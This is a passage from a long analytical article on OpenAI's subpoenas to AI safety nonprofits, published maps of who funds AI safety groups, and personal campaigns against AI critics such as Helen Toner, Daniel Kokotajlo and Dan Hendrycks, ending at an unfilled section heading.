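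The couples then failed at step 2, mainly because they could get much of what they needed elsewhere. The campaign had already agreed to hand over everything it had sent to voters, and experts could testify about whether those messages appealed to hostility towards gay people.

Fisher also limited the privilege to private discussions of strategy and messages among the core group of people running a campaign. It doesn't cover what they send to voters or their appeals for support. He left open the possibility that a well-tailored request for highly relevant internal documents could succeed. Judges have used the test in other political cases, including *Feldman v. AZ* (2017), in which a federal court in Arizona denied state officials' motion to compel.

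### Three of OpenAI's requests under the test

OpenAI's strongest case was for request No. 4, which covered any donations from Musk to Encode or Calvin. Naming a donor can deter others, but that risk was smaller here because Musk was suing OpenAI and Calvin had publicly said there were no donations to reveal. The request was also relevant to OpenAI's counterclaims, since secret payments to its critics would have been evidence that Musk meant to harm the company.

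OpenAI's main difficulty with No. 4 is that it could have requested the documents from Musk, who was a party to the case and had to respond. It could reply that it wanted to check his answers against someone else's records. A judge might have told OpenAI to try Musk first, but would probably have allowed the request in some form. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, thought the subpoenas improper overall. But in a post that thezvi reprints, he accepted that the company had a right to information about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* quotes a more doubtful James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, who found it "really hard" to see the relevance when the links to Musk were so speculative.

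Request No. 5, for the names of all Encode's funders and the size and date of their gifts, would have been much harder to defend. The Supreme Court has repeatedly protected this kind of information. Encode could probably have found donors, particularly in the AI industry, willing to say they would stop giving if OpenAI learned their names. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it needed to know about people with no connection to Musk.

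OpenAI's best answer is that Musk could have used an intermediary, as he did when he gave money to OpenAI, so that a search for his name would find nothing. But OpenAI could have dealt with that possibility less intrusively, for example by asking Encode to swear that it knew of no money from Musk, or by accepting a list of donors that only its outside lawyers could read. Kwon also wanted to know about backers with any competing commercial interest, which went beyond the lawsuit because OpenAI's counterclaims accuse only Musk and xAI. Page pointed out that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

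Page also argued that OpenAI could have learned from Encode's amicus brief who was funding its part in the Musk case. But the brief's funding statement covered only the cost of the brief, so it could not rule out other support from Musk.

Request No. 7, for everything Encode had on SB 53, would probably have failed even without the privilege. Neither Musk's claims nor OpenAI's counterclaims were about the bill, so only material on Musk's involvement in it, if any, could have been relevant under Rule 26.

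The privilege would have protected some of these documents better than others. Encode's private strategy discussions with other supporters of the bill are very close to what Fisher protected. Its appeals to college students for help are not, although a judge could have ordered the names removed. It is less clear whether the privilege covers emails to legislators. Fisher excluded messages to voters, but he also quoted a 2009 Kansas ruling, in a dispute over motor fuel sales, that protected trade associations' planning and their lobbying for members. Fuel retailers were claiming the privilege for their own lobbying strategy when that dispute reached the Tenth Circuit in 2011, so companies rely on it as well as campaigners. OpenAI would have had to show a strong need to see messages from its own former employees, and nothing Kwon wrote establishes one.

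### Broad wording as an opening position

The Proposition 8 case gives some support to Kwon's main legal argument, that broad wording is only a starting point for negotiation. The couples' lawyers initially demanded every version of any written communication with any third party about the measure, which is at least as broad as OpenAI's wording. They later agreed to remove the names of rank-and-file members.

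But critics objected to the subject of the SB 53 request as well as to the word "all". Negotiation can reduce how many emails about the bill a nonprofit has to hand over, but it cannot make the bill relevant to Musk's takeover offer or his donations. Rule 45 also requires the sender to avoid undue burden from the start, rather than leaving the recipient to negotiate it down. Grimmelmann thought OpenAI's approach might be appropriate in a fight between "behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when the target was a nonprofit.

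OpenAI and Encode may not have negotiated at all, since Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. By contrast, when Meta objected that a request for its documents was "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025), OpenAI asked the judge to order Meta to comply. This suggests that OpenAI wanted Meta's documents more than Encode's. OpenAI may also have learned from losing the dispute with Meta in late August. It had just failed to get documents about the bid itself, so it had little reason to expect more success with a nonprofit's emails about a state law.

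### How unusual the subpoenas were

Page called it "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief. He wrote that nonprofits often file such briefs on questions of public policy without becoming parties to the case. He joked that Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, should expect a subpoena too, since she had filed a brief as well. Jennings was a public official reviewing the restructuring, so OpenAI had no comparable reason to wonder who was paying her. But her example does show that filing a brief was not enough on its own to draw a subpoena.

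The journalist Timothy Lee went further and said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering similar cases. He called the tactics "scorched-earth", a description that Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered extremely hyperbolic. Thezvi took a position between Kwon's and Lee's, that sending a subpoena was routine but demanding so much because of an amicus brief was not.

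Courts sometimes make advocacy groups hand over documents in lawsuits to which they are not parties, as happened in the Proposition 8 case. After the measure's sponsors had won protection for their own campaign papers, they sought documents from two groups that had campaigned against it, Equality California and a campaign run by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California. The trial court called the documents' relevance "minimal" but still ordered the groups to produce some, according to eDiscovery Law's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). The court reduced the work by limiting the review to documents that matched a small set of search terms, and it let one group search a central server instead of 75 hard drives.

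The two groups appealed, but the Ninth Circuit left the order in place in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). The judges explained that someone outside the lawsuit can normally appeal such an order only by disobeying it and then appealing the resulting contempt ruling, which is a frightening prospect for a small nonprofit. They helped future coalitions by doubting the trial court's view that the privilege never covers messages between separate organisations. But the groups had not given the court enough information to determine who belonged to their core group. The ACLU of Northern California then said it would turn over documents so that the case could be decided, and welcomed the court's recognition that coalition partners can have private conversations.

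This is the best precedent for OpenAI, because a court in the same federal district enforced subpoenas against nonprofits on a minimal showing of relevance. It would help the company most with request No. 6, on OpenAI's governance, since the restructuring was a central issue in Musk's case, as Proposition 8 was in the couples' case. Even there, Encode's opinions about the restructuring could not show whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. The precedent does little to support the request about SB 53. It also doesn't contradict Page's point about amicus briefs. The ACLU did write to the appeals court as an amicus, but the sponsors had already subpoenaed it, and it wrote partly to tell the judges about the subpoena.

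Chevron's conduct towards Amazon Watch is closer to OpenAI's. Amazon Watch, a California environmental group, had campaigned for years over oil pollution in Ecuador. Chevron subpoenaed it in a racketeering lawsuit against Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had helped win a multibillion-dollar judgment against the company there. In April 2013 Nathanael Cousins, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, quashed the subpoena on First Amendment grounds. Chevron had at least accused Amazon Watch of taking part in the alleged conspiracy. OpenAI had made no such accusation against Encode, so Encode would have had a good chance of getting OpenAI's subpoena quashed too.

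ExxonMobil's legal actions over climate campaigning are less similar. In 2018, before filing any case of its own, the company asked a Texas court to let it question Californian officials and a lawyer involved in climate lawsuits against oil companies. A Texas appeals court ruled in 2020 that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over them. The people ExxonMobil wanted to question were connected with lawsuits against the industry, while most of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had no part in Musk's lawsuit.

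Lee was therefore wrong if he meant that no company had done this before. But a court in the same district had blocked Chevron's use of the tactic 12 years earlier, so it was not "routine" in the reassuring sense that Kwon intended.

The visits to people's homes were more ordinary. Musk's side was also trying to subpoena an outsider, a former OpenAI executive who had briefly been its interim chief executive. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach her in person before a magistrate judge let Musk use Federal Express. Unlike Calvin and Johnston, however, she had been a senior figure at the company during the events in dispute.

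Lee also suggested that OpenAI had failed to supervise aggressive lawyers, which would explain why it made demands it could not justify. He recalled a publication that once asked him to sign a contract making him liable for its legal costs if anyone sued over his article. Its lawyers seemed to have proposed the clause, and nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI's lawyers asked Encode and LASST about different bills, so someone had looked into what each group had been lobbying for, though that could have been an outside lawyer acting alone.

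Under Rule 45, a court can penalise the client or the lawyer for imposing an undue burden, and the recipient does not have to prove that either meant to intimidate anyone. The privilege does not require proof of intent either, because it depends on the effect of disclosure. Calvin's accusation about OpenAI's motive is also harder to prove than Page's complaint that the requests were too broad.

### No ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas

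Laws against SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation") would not have helped the nonprofits much. These laws are meant to stop people from using weak lawsuits to wear down their critics. California's lets a defendant ask a judge early in a case to strike out claims based on protected speech and make the other side pay the legal fees. In March 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco used it against Musk's company X, which had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critic of the platform. Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against such groups. But OpenAI had not sued any of the seven nonprofits, so there was no claim to strike out. They could only object, ask a court to quash the subpoenas, or seek their costs under Rule 45.

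No court is known to have ruled on any of the seven nonprofits' subpoenas. A ruling could appear outside the docket of Musk's case in Oakland, because under Rule 45 disputes go first to the federal court for the area where the recipient has to produce the documents. That place must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business in person. The court there can transfer the dispute to the judge in the main case if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional.

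A fight over Johnston's subpoena would therefore probably have started in Oklahoma, where *Perry* is not binding because the state is outside the Ninth Circuit. He could still have claimed a privilege. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, applied the privilege to a lawsuit between private parties in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987), which Fisher cites. The court told judges to consider how central the information is to the case and whether the other side could get it less intrusively.

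## Published maps of who funds AI safety groups

OpenAI used subpoenas to ask nonprofits who funded them. Journalists, researchers and political groups had been using public records to answer much the same question since 2023. They published donor maps, charts or reports that trace AI safety groups' funding to a small number of funders. The totals in these maps have grown from about $500 million to more than $43 billion, mainly because later mapmakers counted different things.

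### Politico's report on Washington

The first of these maps, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), was more about staff than money. It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

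The grants for which Politico gives amounts come to about $121 million, excluding Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Politico did not calculate this total itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million. The RAND Corporation, another think tank, received $15.5 million, of which $10 million was for biosecurity rather than AI safety. The rest went to the first Horizon fellows and to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk.

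The critics Politico quoted mostly thought the network would help AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only a few companies could cope with, and would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules on the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, giving smaller developers an advantage. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused the same donors of turning the public against AI.

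Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries, and other organisations also do this. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still saw a conflict of interest, because a funder with its own policy goals and ties to AI companies was paying people who might draft the rules. His objection does not depend on any fellow having taken instructions from Open Philanthropy.

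### From half a billion dollars to more than a billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, wrote in the Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on "AI existential risk" since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. Her total also included Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud.

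Weiss-Blatt took her data from the funders' websites and from two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She counted only AI grants, so her total excluded global health, and she left out money for nearer-term AI problems such as privacy, fairness and the effects on jobs. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, about two-thirds of her total, which fits her account of where the money came from. The total may overstate what the groups kept, since some recipients had to return FTX money after the exchange collapsed.

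The higher figure came from adding one organisation, FLI. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries of the public data, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had both omitted FLI's $665 million. Adding it brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion, which she gave as $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

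FLI accounts for 57% of the lower of these totals. That seems to conflict with Weiss-Blatt's description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor, if FLI's $665 million is counted in the same way as other funders' grants. It probably shouldn't be, because FLI may not have spent the money yet, and her post does not say how much it had spent. Her later map also names Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as a major donor to the field, whereas her 2023 article attributed nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk.

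### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025 to argue that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and said their "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. Weiss-Blatt had similarly called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

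The billion dollars in Open Philanthropy grants paid for academic research, conferences and the training of young scientists, among other things. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists examples including Cybench, a Stanford test of whether AI models pose cybersecurity risks, and Redwood Research's work on keeping safety measures effective when a model tries to get around them. Only some of the money went to groups that campaign. To say how much anyone had spent on propaganda, Sacks would have needed to separate those groups' public campaigns from the rest.

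Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared. It described the work it funded as thoughtful and nonpartisan. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that Weiss-Blatt's map showed hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested. He also thought the donors' wealth was irrelevant, because rich people can be right about a risk.

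### How the Bull Moose Project reached $43 billion

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a much larger total in *The $43 Billion Machine*. According to its summary, effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. The summary puts their political giving at more than $611 million.

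The largest item in the $5.9 billion is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. This appears to be everything Coefficient had ever given away, including its grants for global health and animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a tally of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2024 in which AI safety received $336 million out of about $2.8 billion, or 12%. The total can then be reworked as follows:

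1. 12% of $3.9 billion is about $470 million for AI safety, which leaves about $3.4 billion for other causes.
2. Taking that $3.4 billion out of the $5.9 billion leaves about $2.5 billion.
3. If the $5.9 billion also includes the $611 million in political giving, about $1.9 billion remains for everything else, including AI safety grants.

The 12% may be too low for recent years, because Coefficient has increased its AI giving. But even if the share were 25%, about half of the $5.9 billion would still have nothing to do with AI. The Next Web reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Bull Moose's method would add that roughly $1 billion to the "machine", even though those charities mostly provide things like malaria medicine and bed nets.

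Bull Moose counted malaria grants as part of the problem, which reverses an earlier complaint about effective altruists. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that the half billion dollars spent on AI risk could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria.

The $37.8 billion is an estimate of future gifts that also appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors had valued at $380 billion in February 2026. That makes each stake worth $6.84 billion and each pledge $5.47 billion, for a total of $38.3 billion. Transformer rounded each pledge down to $5.4 billion, which gives $37.8 billion. The match suggests that Bull Moose took its figure from Transformer,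 whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Bull Moose's summary leaves out Transformer's caveats about the estimate. Anthropic's valuation could fall, and the co-founders might not keep their pledges. They also have not pledged the money to AI safety or politics, and Transformer expected much of what Anthropic's staff gave through GiveWell and Coefficient to go to causes unrelated to AI. Bull Moose nevertheless describes the pledges as tens of billions in "politically aligned" capital.

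The political figures are also inconsistent. According to Bull Moose's summary, 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats. But in the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies the same percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. He also says the groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which is about ten times the political giving in his group's report. The donors Bull Moose names do strongly favour Democrats. It counts $135 million in political donations from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, and none of it went to Republicans. But Bull Moose also names the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whose support for Democrats may have nothing to do with AI.

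| Estimate | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and Schiff | To 2023 | $330 million | Open Philanthropy's grants on extreme AI risk |
| Longterm Wiki | 2017–2024 | $336 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt | 2014–2023 | $500 million | Existential-risk grants from several effective altruist funders |
| Weiss-Blatt's later post | Not given | $1.1–1.5 billion | Two earlier totals, each with FLI's $665 million added |
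| Coefficient Giving | 2024 only | $450–750 million | All philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| Bull Moose Project | Not given | $5.9 billion | All Coefficient grants, plus other donors |

Coefficient derived its range from a comparison with climate philanthropy, which it put at $9–15 billion in 2023, or about 20 times what it estimated AI safety and security received in 2024. It was asking other donors for money at the time, so it had a reason to make the field look underfunded. Even so, its estimate makes Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion over a decade look plausible, and perhaps low. The estimates are not fully consistent, probably because "safety and security" covers more than the older tallies did.

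### The articles of September and October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people mapping the funding of safety groups were paying more attention to Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published by the Washington Examiner on 17 September, Crozier (2026) described organisations that warn about AI as backed by the company's allies. The term "allies" is broad. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, but both had been funding safety groups before it existed. Their investments give them a financial interest that readers should know about, but do not show that Anthropic directs the groups.

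Wang (2026) went further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. He alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. His main example was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the development of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organise it.

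Wang documents real connections. Page Hedley of Guidelight, who had earlier led the Not For Private Gain letter on OpenAI's restructuring, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety. Encode names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. But some of the other links are weak. Wang points out that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, although FTX had collapsed about two years before Hedley worked at Longview. He also faults Hedley's colleague Steven Adler for having once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress.

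Wang's claim that people with effective altruist ties helped organise the letter is well supported. "Premeditated" is harder to defend, because the letter followed the Hugging Face break-in, which the two companies themselves disclosed on 21 July. Campaigners may have been ready to use an incident like this, as most advocacy groups would be, but Wang's account does not show that they had planned around this one. Staff at every leading American AI company, including Anthropic's rivals, signed the letter.

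### Who produced and promoted the maps

There is no public evidence that an AI company paid for any of these maps. Politico, the Washington Examiner and the Stanford Review are news outlets, and Weiss-Blatt published her research under her own name. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment for Politico's article. Sacks did more than anyone to publicise Weiss-Blatt's work, and he had his own interest as a technology investor with Craft Ventures.

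Bull Moose has the clearest connection to an industry group, through publicity rather than money. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes a New York Post story that reported Bull Moose's totals and quoted Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, on "AI doomerism". The Post did not disclose who funded Build American AI, which is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leamer's quotation shows that an industry-funded group helped promote the argument, but not that it commissioned the report.

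According to Pixel Envy, Bull Moose shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. These ties point to Republican politics at least as much as to the AI industry. Bull Moose also supports laws that large technology companies dislike. In its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), Bull Moose Project applauded a court decision upholding Texas's rules for app stores and the reintroduction of an antitrust bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Pixel Envy places the group on OpenAI's side in a "proxy battle" with Anthropic, which seems right about the report's effect but is too simple an account of the group's motives.

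### A few donors supply most of the money

The maps correctly show that funding is concentrated. In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, supplied a large share of the field's philanthropy, and said that other donors could correct the two funders' "blind spots". The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey, calls Coefficient the biggest funder by far. Tallinn's much smaller fund allocated about $29 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

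Some organisations depend heavily on one funder. Weiss-Blatt calculated that Open Philanthropy had supplied more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money, and Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely. Coefficient says many of its grantees want to keep its main donor's share of their funding below half, and it has sometimes offered to match gifts from others. It also conceded that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI policy might not be a good fit for Good Ventures. This gives some support to Bull Moose's complaint about partisanship, although Coefficient was trying to find other donors for those groups.

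A common funder does not make the groups a single campaign. Coefficient, the field's largest donor, did not fund PauseAI US, one of the most radical groups, which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. The maps also do not account for opponents of OpenAI from outside AI safety, such as Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation.

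The more serious problem may arise if AI company employees start to fund the groups that check those companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The research group Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety has no published policy on gifts from their employees. OpenAI may also gain influence over the field through its foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The published maps contain little information about that money.

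### Much of the money is on the public record

Large parts of the network that funds AI safety groups are easier to trace than most political funding, so calling them secret is misleading. Weiss-Blatt could produce her 2023 total because the funders had published their grants. Wang found Encode's supporters on Encode's own website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's website names Tallinn as the original source of its money.

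Some connections are less open. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final. More recently, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleged that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, a group that appeals to conservatives worried about AI, without announcing the connection. If that is accurate, conservatives who joined had good reason to want to know, even though the Center's own grants from Coefficient are public.

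The law permits more secrecy in political advocacy, because a nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can campaign on policy without publishing its donors' names. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules, had more than $50 million in the bank in April 2026. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, so at least $30 million probably came from undisclosed donors.

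Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) points out that Build American AI has the same legal form and the same right to keep its donors private. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, argues that moving funds between Leading the Future's committees and Build American AI hides the money's source. Leamer was therefore speaking for an organisation that does not have to name its donors when he criticised a network whose largest grantmaker publishes its grants.

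### Tarbell's grants to journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI through fellowships at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and The Verge, and through grants for individual stories. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* identified Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund among its funders. All four have close ties to effective altruism.

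According to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Tarbell's grants average more than $7,600 per article and can reach $20,000. Tarbell says that its donors are not involved in the journalism, that an independent panel scores the applications, and that its staff never see a story before publication. The Dossier replies that choosing which stories to fund is a form of editorial power, especially since Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the panelists disagree.

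The best argument in the dispute is that a funder can make one kind of story more common without changing a word of it. Tarbell's safeguards protect the writing more than the choice of subject. But The Dossier gives no example of a false or distorted article that Tarbell paid for. It also claims that readers have "no way of knowing" about the funding, even though it opens with the disclosure line that appears at the end of the articles.

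Tarbell is also harder to treat as an arm of Anthropic because it does not accept contributions from companies that develop the most advanced AI or, at present, from their employees. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is still an indirect link, though he told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to his philanthropy. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient and has investigated Build American AI. Transformer discloses this funding and has printed sharp criticism of Anthropic's influence over safety groups, but readers still have reason to check its reporting on Coefficient's opponents against other sources.

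### Public concern about AI

As evidence that donors had manufactured public concern, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the countries differ in far more than the presence of effective altruist donors, including their economies, their media and how freely people can criticise technology. To support his claim, Sacks would have needed evidence that the campaigns made Americans more worried.

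The worries people report also fit his explanation badly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic would presumably have preferred a different answer, which makes its result more credible. Adelstein had made the same point to Roytburg, saying that people were worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors spent a billion dollars making Americans afraid of extinction, the spending seems to have had little effect.

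Still, the funded groups have had some influence on the debate. FLI and the Center for AI Safety organised the two open letters that made extinction risk a major news story in 2023. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, said that year that AI extinction fears had "largely won the public debate". But for most of the past decade the donors paid for work aimed at elite institutions, and safety groups have only recently made a large effort to reach everyone else.

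That effort does include paying for attention. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. FLI has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Such campaigns may well increase public concern, but most are too recent to explain the distrust Sacks complained about in 2025.

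The industry's supporters also pay for attention. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit people to its list of at least 500,000 supporters. Some critics think AI companies encourage the fear of extinction. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the industry talks about future dangers to protect itself from regulation, much as tobacco companies once called for more research. He and Sacks both think powerful interests are promoting the fear of AI, but they disagree about which ones benefit.

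## Campaigns against individual advocates, lawmakers and journalists

People who warn about AI have been targeted personally as well as over their donors. Altman tried to remove one critic from OpenAI's board, and a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $8 million trying to keep another out of Congress. People at OpenAI have faced hostility too, and in 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

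### Critics inside OpenAI

In October 2023, Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI and a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, co-wrote a paper on how governments and AI companies can make their promises believable. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

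The following month, The New York Times reported that Altman had told Toner the paper could hurt the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. According to The New Yorker, he then spoke to other directors separately about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. Toner later said publicly that Altman had lied to them. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

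Both sides accept that Altman tried to remove Toner, but they disagree about whether he was dishonest in doing so. OpenAI's directors ran a charity and owed their duty to its mission, so it was arguably part of Toner's job to point out that the company's closest rival had handled a release more carefully, though most chief executives would be annoyed if a director made such a comparison publicly. The attempt to remove her also lost Altman the trust of directors he needed. They dismissed him on 17 November, but he was back within days and Toner lost her seat.

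OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and its exit documents warned that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. This does not prove that he lied, since he could have signed them without noticing every clause, but the terms were clearly more than a stray clause. Within a week of Vox's first article, OpenAI had dropped them and released most former employees from their promises.

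This case has the clearest outcome of those covered here. OpenAI admitted that Kokotajlo's complaint was accurate, and other former employees could then speak. Kokotajlo has kept criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and he also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

### Hendrycks, Clark and charges of self-interest

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That July, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Because the bill required audits, opponents accused Hendrycks of promoting a law that could bring his company customers.

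Hendrycks did have a stake in Gray Swan, and legislators had good reason to want to know about it. He soon announced that he would give up his shares and advise the company without pay, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their investments too. The charge about his motives is much weaker. His group had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk before Gray Swan launched, and there is no public evidence that he shaped the audit rule to suit the company. He also divested while the bill was still before the legislature, giving up the profit he was accused of seeking.

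David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called himself an optimist about technology but said he was afraid of systems that nobody fully understood. Regulatory capture is when a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, in this case allegedly by burdening smaller competitors with paperwork. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

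Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. A week later Dario Amodei wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard and that the California law it had endorsed exempted small companies.

Amodei's second point is the best answer to Sacks, because SB 53's revenue threshold puts the law's heaviest duties on Anthropic and spares almost every startup. Sacks had a stronger case about Anthropic's influence. In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, argued that the industry would probably not have set up its main super PAC if Anthropic hadn't been trying to advance state laws. But a company can have a lot of influence over regulation and still believe what it says about the danger.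 Sacks, who has since started his own AI super PAC, offered no evidence that Clark's fear was insincere.

### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

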